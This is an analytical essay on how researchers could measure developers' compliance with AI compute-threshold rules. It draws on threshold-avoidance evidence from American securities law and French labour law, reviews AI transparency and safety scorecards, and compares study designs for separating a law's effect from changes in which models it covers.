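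She could try to convert 2026 compute into its 2023 equivalent, but the estimates in the table above put the equivalent of a 10^25 run anywhere from 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^27, a range wider than the gap between the EU and American thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends against using this adjusted figure, called effective compute, in regulation, because researchers have not agreed which measure of performance to base it on or when to measure performance.

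Models from different years can be matched by capability score or by rank instead of by compute, but the two methods pick different models. A 2026 model with GPT-4's 2023 score is no longer a leading model, while one that ranks where GPT-4 did in 2023 is far more capable than GPT-4. Capability scores also depend on how much reasoning the tester allows. If the 2023 score comes from short answers and the 2026 score from long chains of reasoning, part of the difference reflects the test settings, so a researcher comparing them would have to record those settings as well as the scores.

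## What happened under other laws with fixed size thresholds

Compute thresholds are too new to have produced much evidence about how developers respond to them, but economists have studied two older laws with fixed size thresholds in detail. An American rule spares companies a costly audit if outsiders hold shares worth less than $75 million, and a set of French labour laws applies to firms with 50 or more employees. Companies clustered just below both thresholds, though researchers disagree about whether the French firms were really that small or underreported their headcount.

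### How economists detect avoidance

If a law gives firms a reason to stay small, unusually many firms should be just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, a pattern called bunching. To measure the excess below the threshold, economists have to estimate how many firms would have been that size without the law.

Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, describes the usual method. The researcher sorts firms into bins of equal width by size and counts the firms in each. She then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold because the law may have distorted them. The curve predicts how many firms those bins would normally contain, and the excess is

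B = Σ (n − n̂)

where n is the actual number of firms in a bin, n̂ is the predicted number, and the sum covers the omitted bins below the threshold. The method assumes that firms far from the threshold do not react to it, and that without the law the counts would change smoothly with size.

A related method is the density test, which the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. It estimates the density of firms (the number per unit of size) separately on each side of the threshold and compares the two estimates at the threshold itself:

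θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

Here f₊ is the density just above the threshold and f₋ is the density just below it. If there are 120 firms per million dollars of size just below the threshold and 80 just above, θ is ln(80 ÷ 120), or about −0.41. The test calculates how likely a gap that large would be by chance.

Researchers often run this test before a regression discontinuity study, which compares outcomes just above and just below a cutoff and assumes that luck decided who ended up on which side. The textbook chapter *Regression discontinuity designs* gives the example of students who know a university's exact admission score. The most determined of those who just miss it may retake the exam, so the students just above the cutoff differ from those just below in determination as well as luck.

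### The $75 million threshold in American securities law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, which are the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to attest to them. Small companies complained that the cost was out of proportion to their size. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, let companies with a public float below $75 million delay compliance. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors and other insiders. The SEC extended the delay several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's attestation.

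Dharmapala collected about 161,000 observations of the public float that companies reported for the fiscal years 1993 to 2015. The data show no detectable bunching at $75 million from 1993 to 2002. From 2003 to 2015, 257 more observations fell between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 that a fitted curve predicted, an excess of 19%.

The range contains nine $1 million bins, with about 148 expected observations each. The excess of 257 observations equals about 1.7 bins (257 ÷ 148), which means that companies near the threshold reduced their float by about $1.7 million on average. That average includes companies that did nothing. Dharmapala calculates that reductions of this size make sense if complying had a net cost of roughly $4 million to $6 million over the years that a company expected to stay below the threshold.

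Much of the bunching was at $69 million to $71 million, some way below the threshold. The SEC measures a company's float on one day each year, and the company cannot fully control its share price on that day, so a cautious company leaves a margin.

The estimate has weaknesses. The "missing" companies above the threshold were too few to account for all the extra ones below it, unless Dharmapala used the pre-2003 data to predict the normal numbers. Other rules changed at $75 million, including the deadlines for annual reports, so the audit may not explain all the bunching. Until 2007, only companies above the threshold could use a simplified form to sell new shares. This gave some companies a reason to be above it, which would have hidden some of the avoidance.

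Bunching shows that companies stayed small but not how they did it. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared exempt companies with companies that were already covered. The covered companies were a useful comparison group because the threshold no longer mattered much to them. Until December 2005, they could leave the regime only if both their float and their revenue stayed below $25 million for two years. The study included only companies worth $150 million or less. It repeated the comparison for 1999 to 2001, before the act, sorting companies by the later rule. It also controlled for stock market movements, which can push a company over the threshold without any decision by its managers.

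After the act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below $75 million a year later, relative to the comparison group. Gao and colleagues found that these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The companies also published more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter that ended on the test date, which would lower the share price on that date.

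The two groups were not very alike. The median float was $24.8 million for exempt companies and $90.9 million for covered ones, so many of the exempt companies were far below the threshold. The study also left out companies that delisted during the year, even though delisting was another way to escape the act. Dharmapala cites a study by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, which found that the act made small American companies more likely to sell themselves to private buyers, compared with similar companies abroad.

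Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the threshold to measure how the rule affected the companies it covered. These companies reported their earnings more conservatively but bore real costs, and on balance the rule reduced the market value of small firms. According to Dharmapala, Iliev compared companies just above the threshold in 2004 with those just below it, using a sample of 301 companies.

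Some of the companies just below the threshold had put themselves there deliberately. Iliev therefore used each company's float in 2002 to predict whether it would have to comply. The SEC had not yet announced the exemption, so companies could not have adjusted their float in response to it.

A company's 2002 float becomes less useful for predicting whether the law covers it as the company grows or shrinks. *Regression discontinuity designs* examines data from a later study that ran to 2009 and finds no obvious jump in compliance at $75 million of 2002 float. With 2004 float, the share of companies that complied jumps by 24 percentage points at the threshold, but by 2004 companies had had time to adjust. A researcher must therefore choose between a measure that companies could not manipulate and one that still predicts who is covered. AI developers replace their models quickly, so a plan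 from before the AI Act would become outdated even sooner.

The chapter adds that such a study estimates a rule's effect only at the threshold. If the SEC had set the threshold where costs and benefits were about equal, the estimate would be close to zero even if the rule greatly benefited shareholders of larger companies.

The threshold stayed at $75 million from 2003 to 2015 while prices rose. Dharmapala puts its inflation-adjusted equivalent in the earlier period at $57 million, so a company that only kept pace with inflation could have crossed it. Congress also changed the covered group in 2012 by exempting many newly listed companies for five years, even if their float exceeded $75 million. Congress has raised other thresholds too. In 2018 it raised the asset thresholds for stricter bank supervision, and in 2000 it raised the threshold for notifying the antitrust authorities of mergers,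 which now adjusts every year. Annual adjustment offsets inflation, but a company that grows in real terms still crosses the threshold.

### The 50-employee threshold in French labour law

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council to represent the staff and give it a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. They must also form a health and safety committee, introduce a profit-sharing plan and send the government details of their employment contracts every month.

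*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) estimated the cost of these duties from the sizes of French firms. The tax records covered all firms from 1995 to 2007, and the main estimates cover manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000.

In most countries the number of firms falls with size in a regular pattern called a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^(−β). On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. In France the line has a spike at 49 employees and then a gap. From about 59 employees it continues at the same slope but lower down, as if someone had multiplied the number of firms at every size by a constant T. In the researchers' model,

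T = τ^(−(β − 1) ÷ (1 − θ))

where τ is the cost of an employee above the threshold relative to below it, and θ measures how quickly output rises as a firm adds staff. They estimated β at about 1.8 and took θ to be 0.8 from earlier research, which gives τ = 1.023. The duties therefore cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Putting these values back into the formula gives T = 1.023^(−4) ≈ 0.91, or about 9% fewer large firms than the pattern below the threshold would predict.

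The 2.3% estimate depends heavily on the assumed θ, falling to 0.7% if θ is 0.9 and rising to 5.9% if θ is 0.5. The paper estimates the wider economic cost at 3.4% of GDP if French wages adjust only partly to the regulation and 1.3% if they adjust fully.

Firms also stayed longer just below the threshold. Garicano and colleagues found that 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. About 550 firms a year still grew from 49 or fewer employees to 50 or more and joined the regulated group, compared with about 700 that crossed the 48-employee mark, where no new duties began.

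This design avoids the problem of a changing group because it compares firms of different sizes in the same year, not the same law at two dates. However, its accuracy depends on how well a power law describes firm sizes. The researchers excluded firms with fewer than ten employees from their main estimates, partly because other rules start at ten.

A larger problem is that employers themselves declare the sizes in the tax records. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt firm sizes from individual-level data and report that neither the spike at 49 nor the lasting drop above it appears there. They conclude that many employers manipulate the number they declare. IPP's policy brief *Do firms under-report their workforce at 49 employees?* (2022) explains why this could work. The legal headcount is hard to calculate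 and is not public, so whether a firm has to comply depends in practice on what it declares.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that employers were under-declaring their staff, because those who lie risk large fines and prison. Askenazy and colleagues reply that under-declaring in tax records carries no substantial sanction. One result in the earlier paper fits their account: the drop at 50 employees was less clear in a different dataset, built from information on individual workers. Garicano and colleagues argued that their estimate was safe because it rests mainly on the lower line above the threshold and not on the spike. That argument fails if the lower line also comes from false declarations.

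The disagreement matters for policy because a firm that hires a 50th worker but reports 49 has not limited its growth. Askenazy and colleagues also compared firms on either side of the threshold and followed firms over time, and found that the threshold may have only limited effects on growth and performance. If so, the French rules cost the economy less than 3.4% of GDP, but compliance with them is also lower.

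American companies also have some discretion over their figures. A 2016 study by Gao, summarised by Dharmapala, found that companies facing higher audit costs classified more of their shareholders as insiders, which lowers the float they report. *The float you can't check*, a blog post by the software vendor Ideagen, says that no audit procedure covers the share count.

### Which findings could carry over to compute thresholds

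Companies' responses to both older laws suggest that some will avoid a threshold if the duties above it are costly and they can control the measure. Training compute is easier to control than a share price, since a developer chooses it before training starts. Because the EU adds later fine-tuning to a model's total, a developer might still leave a margin, as the American companies did. Bunching below 10^25 FLOP could therefore be spread over a range such as 7 × 10^24 to 10^25.

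A developer gives up little capability by staying below the threshold if the planned run is only slightly above it. The table shows how much capability a developer would lose by cutting a planned run to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues and the rates of gain given in the last section.

| Planned run (FLOP) | Capability lost | Equivalent progress of the best models |
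|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.03 units | About three weeks |
| 2 × 10^25 | 0.13 units | About three months |
| 5 × 10^25 | 0.29 units | About six months |

A start-up might well accept a three-week setback to avoid the EU's evaluation and security duties, but a company competing for the lead is unlikely to accept a six-month one. If so, avoidance would mostly involve smaller developers with training runs just over the threshold. Likewise, in Garicano and colleagues' model of French firms, those that choose to stay at 49 employees would otherwise have been only moderately larger.

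A firm's incentive to stay below a threshold depends on whether the costs of crossing it are one-off or recurring, as well as on their size. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, model the French duties as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax in each later period it is above the threshold. An AI law may have a similar structure, because a developer has to write its first safety framework and hire people to run evaluations, but can reuse much of that work for its next model. A company that already has a covered model would then have little reason to keep its next one below the threshold. Avoidance would come mainly from companies without one, which would reduce the number of newcomers in the covered set.

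Some of the American companies' methods would not work for compute. The companies could depress their share price for one quarter because the test took place on one day a year, but a model's compute total can only go up. AI developers can, however, use distillation, which had no equivalent for those companies. Splitting one model into several releases would not help in the EU if they all came from the same pre-training run. Keeping a model out of the EU would be similar to leaving the stock market, as some small American companies did.

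The data problem in the French dispute could also arise with AI models. If the compute figures in notifications to the Commission bunched just below 10^25, a researcher could not tell from them whether developers were training smaller models or understating their compute. She would need an independent record, as Askenazy and colleagues did. Cloud companies' records of chip use could serve for developers that rent their chips, but not for those that own them.

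Public data are poorly suited to a density test at the EU threshold. Epoch AI's list of 33 models starts at 10^25 FLOP, so it cannot show an excess of models below that point. Epoch's wider database includes smaller models, but its estimates from test scores are imprecise. Given their average error, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, which would blur any bunching. Qwen-2.5 72B is known to be slightly below the threshold, but one such model is not evidence of avoidance, because some models would fall there even if no developer were avoiding the threshold.

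There is also no good estimate of how models would be distributed by training compute without the law. Dharmapala had ten years of data from before the American exemption, but the first model above 10^25 FLOP appeared only in 2023. Training runs have grown so fast since then that the number of models that would normally be near the threshold changes every year.

Even with exact compute figures, there would be few models near the threshold to count. If developers ignored the threshold, a model in a narrow band around it would be about equally likely to be on either side. With ten models in the band, eight or more would be below the threshold by chance about 5.5% of the time, so at least nine would have to be below it to show avoidance at the usual 5% significance level. Moderate avoidance would probably go undetected for years.

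## What the first records of compliance with AI rules can show

Nobody can yet test properly whether developers avoid the compute thresholds, but there is some data on their other behaviour. Two outside groups regularly publish scorecards of AI companies, and regulators have begun to build an official record. The scorecards started before the laws applied, so they could serve as a baseline. However, each edition scores a different list of companies, so changes in the average score reflect both changes in behaviour and changes in the list.

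### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information (indicators) it makes public about its main model, such as the size of the training data or the amount of training compute. The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13. The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, but 55 of those in the 2025 edition are new and only nine are unchanged.

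| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Joined | | Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Writer | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |
| Left | | Cohere, Inflection | Adept, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Stability AI |
| Average, all companies | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Average, the six in every edition | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
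| Average, the nine in the last two editions | | 55.3 | 49.2 |

The six companies in every edition are AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their averages, and those of the nine, come from the scores and year-to-year changes in the two papers. The 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage but 46 and 31 elsewhere, and only the second pair reproduces its published average.

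Both trends rise and then fall, but the fall is much smaller among companies that stayed. The average for all companies fell by 17.2 points between 2024 and 2025, while the nine companies in both editions fell by 6.1. A variant of the decomposition described earlier accounts for the rest. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and they made up 4 of the 13 companies, which lowered the average by

4/13 × (49.2 − 21.5) ≈ 8.5 points.

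The five companies that left had averaged 62.6 in 2024, against 55.3 for the nine that stayed. Losing them lowered the average by another

5/14 × (62.6 − 55.3) ≈ 2.6 points.

Almost two-thirds of the fall therefore came from the change in companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the results, mentioned the new criteria and the four new companies. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported the drop from 58 to 40 as a decline in overall disclosure.

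Changes in the list of developers do not always affect the average this much. Between 2023 and 2024 the average rose by 21 points, and the eight developers in both editions improved by an average of 19. The six newcomers in 2024 scored only about a point lower than the others.

IBM also had a large effect on the 6.1-point average fall. Its score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history, while the other eight companies' scores fell by almost 11 points on average.

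### Who fills in the form

The team changed how it collected information with every edition. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, which could include information the companies had never published. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that these new disclosures added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. Without them it would have been about 44, a much smaller improvement on the 2023 average of 37.

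In 2025 only seven companies wrote their own reports, and they averaged 54. The team compiled reports for the other six, which averaged 25. Wan and colleagues see two reasons for the gap. A company can disclose facts that outsiders would never find, and companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive anyway. To check the second explanation, the team looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as open weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6, and the others scored 3.5, so the reporting method does not explain the whole gap.

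Of the nine companies in both of the last two editions, Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports in 2025. The average score of the other seven fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. That is the smallest estimate of the decline, and it is probably too small because it excludes the two companies that stopped reporting, and refusing to write a report can reduce transparency.

Some of the decline is real. OpenAI named its cloud provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and then stopped. Mistral, however, lost the point for open weights because the team scored a different product, the closed Medium 3 instead of the open Mistral 7B. All nine companies had a new main model by 2025, so comparing the same companies still means comparing different models.

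### The largest developers and the rest

The average index score is weak evidence about the companies that the compute thresholds were meant to reach. The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, and none of them has a model on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. In 2024 Writer reported training compute of 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP and AI21 Labs reported 6.0 × 10^23, both less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

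Five of the nine companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, have models on Epoch's list. Their average score fell from 52.4 in 2024 to 34.2 in 2025, while the average for the other four, AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer, rose from 59.0 to 68.0. The average for all nine fell only modestly because these gains partly offset the steep fall among the largest developers. Mistral's 37-point loss made that fall steeper, but the other four large developers still lost 13.5 points on average.

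For a researcher studying large developers, the headline figure of 17 points was therefore about right, but only by coincidence. Correcting for the companies that joined and left would have made her estimate less accurate unless she also separated large developers from small ones.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a scorecard with a similar problem. A panel of experts gives companies letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and the institute converts the grades to numbers, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

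The Future of Life Institute's safety index has covered more companies with each edition. In 2024 it covered six, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the July edition, added the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Independent counted eight companies in the December 2025 edition, including Alibaba Cloud. By July 2026 there were nine, including Mistral.

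The three leading labs have improved slightly since July 2025. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports index scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, up from 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. Their average rose from 2.17 to 2.32.

But the average for all companies fell. In July 2025 it was 1.40 for seven companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies by letter in six areas, and converting the letters to numbers gives an average of about 1.1. The true figure may be closer to 1.2, because the conversion is 0.1 to 0.2 too low for the three leaders, whose exact scores are known. Part of the decline comes from adding low-scoring companies, but xAI's grade also fell from a D to an F.

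Rankings have the same weakness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta climbed from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's fall alone would have moved Meta up one place. According to Axios, the reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The leaders' scores still rose, because an overall score combines 37 indicators and one broken promise has little effect on it.

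### The code of practice

The official record starts with the EU's code of practice, which independent experts wrote to explain how providers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show compliance another way. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index, seven had signed in full when Wan and colleagues wrote: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI had signed in part. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed.

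The list of signatories names companies rather than models, and it is a poor guide to which companies have models above the threshold. IBM and Writer signed although neither is on Epoch's list, while Meta is on Epoch's list and did not sign.

Signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on the index than the other companies, but without IBM the gap is about four points. Companies already inclined to disclose were probably more willing to sign, and that seems a better explanation for the gap than an effect of the code. The code came out while the team was already scoring companies, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not affected how much companies disclosed.

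### Published summaries and requests for information

The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a general-purpose model, whether or not the model passes 10^25 FLOP. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five summaries and found that all met the Act's standard except Microsoft's summary for its Phi model.

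A pass rate of 80% would be a misleading measure of compliance, because the study could grade only summaries that existed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Counting those three companies as failures would lower the rate from four out of five to four out of eight, and adding every other provider without a summary would lower it further. A researcher would also need release dates, because the Act gives older models a grace period. Good summaries came from small open-source developers such as Hugging Face and Swiss AI, so if the large companies start to publish, the average quality of summaries could fall while compliance improves.

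At the end of August 2026, the Commission reportedly sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. Epoch's list has only 12 developers, so either Epoch has missed many or, more plausibly, the Commission also wrote to companies with smaller models. The number of requests does not show which models the Commission considers to have systemic risk, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the rules.

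### Safety frameworks under California's law

The safety frameworks that California now requires of large developers are public, so anyone can check whether a company has one. But some companies had them before the law required them. Google already had its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025, and seven of the 13 companies in that year's Transparency Index disclosed risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would hold back a model or test it further. Counting the frameworks on company websites in 2026 would therefore overstate the law's effect, because the count would include work that companies had done voluntarily.

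A framework describes a company's procedures. It does not by itself show which of the company's models, if any, took more than 10^26 operations to train. The separate transparency reports name a model, but companies also publish reports on models below the threshold, so a report alone does not prove that the law covers the model.

Compute figures would show which models exceed a threshold, but the companies best placed to provide them mostly do not. In the 2025 Transparency Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run. The models with the highest estimated compute came from the most secretive developers. Google said that exact FLOP figures, together with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Developers earned 17% of the available points in the index's compute section in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, though changes in both the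 companies and the indicators affect the comparison.

### What the dates allow

The 2025 Transparency Index cannot measure the effect of the AI Act. Its team asked companies to pick their main models as of May 2025, three months before the Act's duties for these models began. The index was published in December, before California's law took effect. A researcher who compared the 2024 edition with a future one would therefore attribute to the laws a change that had largely happened without them. The 2025 edition is a better baseline, at least for the companies that remain in later editions.

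Wan and colleagues found one sign that the code had changed what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk, to its safety framework. This is a single case, but such a specific match is more informative than a change in an average.

They also predict that disclosure about training data will improve in the 2026 edition because the Act now requires summaries, and they aligned the index's data indicators with the Commission's template. If the same companies score higher on those indicators but change little on indicators that no law covers, that would be reasonable evidence that the rule worked. It would not be evidence about the effect of the 10^25 threshold, because the duty to publish a summary applies on both sides of it. For the duties that start at the threshold, such as evaluating models and reporting serious incidents, there is no reliable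 public list of covered models and no public rate of compliance.

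## Study designs that compare like with like

A researcher with a complete list of covered models and a record of how providers had tested them would still have to decide which earlier models to compare with which later ones. Six designs could help separate a law's effect from the effect of changes in which models it covers. Each answers a slightly different question, and developers release few models near the thresholds, which limits all six.

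### Fixed groups of developers

The simplest design sorts companies into groups once, using information from before the law took effect, and reports each group's results separately. For the AI Act, the first group could be the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which ends just before the duties began. The second could be companies that first crossed the threshold later. Newcomers cannot affect the first group's results, which show whether the companies originally above the threshold changed their behaviour.

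The group of companies being studied has to stay the same. If the researcher picked new "leading developers" each year from that year's largest training runs, careful companies could replace careless ones, and the group's average would rise even though no company had changed.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count models or companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have 19 of the 33 models on the list. If those three had outside experts test all their models and the other nine companies had none tested, 58% of models but only 25% of companies would have outside testing. Counting companies makes more sense when each applies one policy to everything it releases, because additional models from the same company then add little information.

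A researcher who attributes the first group's change to the law has to assume that these companies would otherwise have carried on as before. Comparing them with the newcomers does not remove that assumption, because the law covers both groups. The two groups may also face different enforcement. In its guidelines, the Commission promises "particular consideration" to providers that had no model with systemic risk on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so if newcomers test less, more lenient enforcement may be the reason.

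### The same compute, or the same distance from the frontier

A researcher can also compare models in the same band of compute in both periods, such as 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This shows whether developers now take more care with a training run of a given size. It assumes that runs of that size are comparable in both periods, but as described earlier, the later models are more capable and some come from companies new to this scale. Cheaper computing helps those companies reach it. At Epoch AI's rate, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, so the same run costs less than half as much after three years.

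A second band just below the threshold, from 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, would provide a useful comparison. Better methods and cheaper chips affect both bands, but the duties apply only to the upper one. If external testing rose by 15 points in the upper band and 5 in the lower one, the difference of 10 points would be a better estimate of the law's effect than 15. That estimate would still be wrong if some of the less careful developers had moved into the lower band to avoid the law.

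Researchers can compare models at the same distance from the frontier to test whether developers handle one year's leading models more carefully than those of an earlier year. The groups would be similar in size, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The design assumes that leading models attract similar money and attention every year, and that the researcher knows the size of the largest run.

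Selecting models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run assumes that the largest run is publicly known. With Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the group starts at 5 × 10^25 and contains seven models with published estimates. If some developer had secretly used 10^27 FLOP, the group would start at 10^26, and only three of the seven would remain. Selecting by rank is safer because one hidden run can push only one model out of the group. Epoch AI, for example, labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at release.

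The group also poorly matches the set of models the law covers. In 2023 the largest run was Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the group would have included models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. By 2028, on the median forecast, it would leave out most of the models that the Act newly covers. If the Act's main effect is to make smaller developers test their models, this design will not detect it.

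### Reweighting and comparison groups

Reweighting keeps every model but counts some more heavily than others, so that the mix in one year matches the mix in another. In the invented example from earlier, leading developers had 10 of the 20 covered models in year 1 and 20 of the 80 in year 3. To match the year 1 mix, the researcher gives each year 3 model from a leading developer a weight of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 and each of the others a weight of 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.17. The weighted testing rate in year 3 is 70%, compared with 60% in year 1.

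This method estimates how testing would have changed if the law had kept covering the same mix of developers. It gives the same result as the decomposition with year 1 shares and also relies on the assumption that the recorded characteristics capture every difference that matters. Its advantage is that a statistical model can produce the weights from many characteristics at once.

Neither method shows what would have happened without the law. For that, difference-in-differences adds models that the law does not cover, and Sant'Anna and Xu worked out how to do this when the mix changes. With yes-or-no groups their approach amounts to

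effect = Σ s₃ × [(c₃ − c₁) − (u₃ − u₁)]

where s₃ is a group's share of the covered models in year 3, c is the rate among its covered models, u is the rate among its uncovered models, and the subscripts mark the year. The table extends the invented example with models below the threshold, half of them from leading developers in both years.

| Group | Covered models tested, year 1 to year 3 | Uncovered models tested, year 1 to year 3 | Effect of the law |
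|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 80% to 90% | 50% to 60% | 0 points |
| Other developers | 40% to 50% | 20% to 20% | +10 points |

Leading developers tested all their models more, whether or not the law covered them, so the law had no effect on their testing. The law raised testing by 10 points among other developers, who have 75% of the covered models in year 3, so the average effect is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points. A researcher who didn't separate the two groups of developers would see testing stay at 60% for covered models and rise from 35% to 40% for uncovered ones, and would wrongly conclude that the law had reduced testing by 5 points.

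Many published methods adjust for such characteristics but average the effect over the covered models from both periods. Here 30% of those models come from leading developers and 70% from others, so the estimate is 7 points instead of 7.5. Sant'Anna and Xu prove that the error always equals the difference between the average effect on models from both periods and the average effect on the later models. The error would therefore be zero if the law affected leading developers and others equally, however much the mix had changed.

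Their own estimator combines a prediction of each model's outcome with weights. It sorts the models into four sets (covered or not, early or late). Each model's weight is the probability that a model with its characteristics is covered and late, divided by the probability that such a model belongs to its own set. In the example, covered models from year 1 get a weight of 20 ÷ 10 = 2 if a leading developer made them and 60 ÷ 10 = 6 if not. The unequal weights reduce precision, so these 20 models provide about as much information as 16 equally weighted ones.

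The method needs three assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without the law, covered and uncovered models with the same characteristics would have changed by the same amount.
- **No anticipation.** Developers did not change their behaviour before the law took effect. This is doubtful for the AI Act, because they had known about the 10^25 threshold for at least a year.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of model that is covered after the law must also have some chance of appearing in the other three sets.

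Training compute decides which models are covered, so researchers cannot match covered and uncovered models in the EU on compute, except for the few whose status the Commission has changed. They have to compare larger models with smaller ones and assume that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the regulation. Models that developers keep out of the EU could match covered ones on compute, but a developer that tests its European models more thoroughly may well test its other models more thoroughly too.

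### Just above and just below 10^25

A regression discontinuity study would compare models just above the threshold with models just below it, all released after the duties began. Because both groups come from the same period, year-to-year changes in the covered set don't affect the result. The study would estimate the duties' effect on models at the threshold, assuming that nothing else changes abruptly there. This assumption fails when developers deliberately keep models below the threshold, as happened with the American audit rule, where companies avoided crossing the cutoff.

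There are few models to compare within a factor of two of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI lists nine with estimates between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its published tables and notes point to at least three more between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, including Qwen-2.5 72B and Meta's video generator Movie Gen. Some of the 22 models that Epoch cannot confidently place may also be in this range, so the total is at least 12 and could be more than twice that.

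None of the nine models could be used in such a study yet, because they all came out before the duties began. Any on sale in the EU are still in their grace period, so a study now would compare two groups, neither of which has to meet the duties yet.

Errors in the compute estimates also smooth away the jump that this design is meant to detect, as *Estimating the Variance of Measurement Errors in Running Variables* (2017) explains. Suppose that 50% of models just below the threshold and 80% of those just above it are externally tested. If a third of the models on each side really belong on the other, the researcher will see 60% below and 70% above, so a jump of 30 points will look like 10. Errors of that size are realistic for models whose compute Epoch infers from test scores, since those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

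Corrections exist, but they require information about the errors. One of the corrections in *The Devil is in the Tails* (2016) assumes that errors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. It is poorly suited to Epoch's estimates from test scores, which tend to be too high for newer models.

*When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (Dong and Kolesár, 2021) shows that a researcher can ignore the errors if the recorded figure puts every unit on the correct side of the cutoff and outcomes vary smoothly with that figure. If units near the cutoff might be on the wrong side, she can drop them, which economists call doughnut trimming. For figures accurate to within 30%, as the Commission asks of providers, she would drop every model between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If Epoch's nine estimates were that accurate, only Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Nvidia's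 Nemotron-4 340B would remain. With errors of up to a factor of three, Epoch's margin for its "confident" estimates, she would have to drop all nine.

Providers' own compute estimates would work much better than outside ones. They are more accurate, and they determine which duties a provider follows even when the true figure is different, because in practice a provider notifies the Commission if its own estimate is above 10^25.

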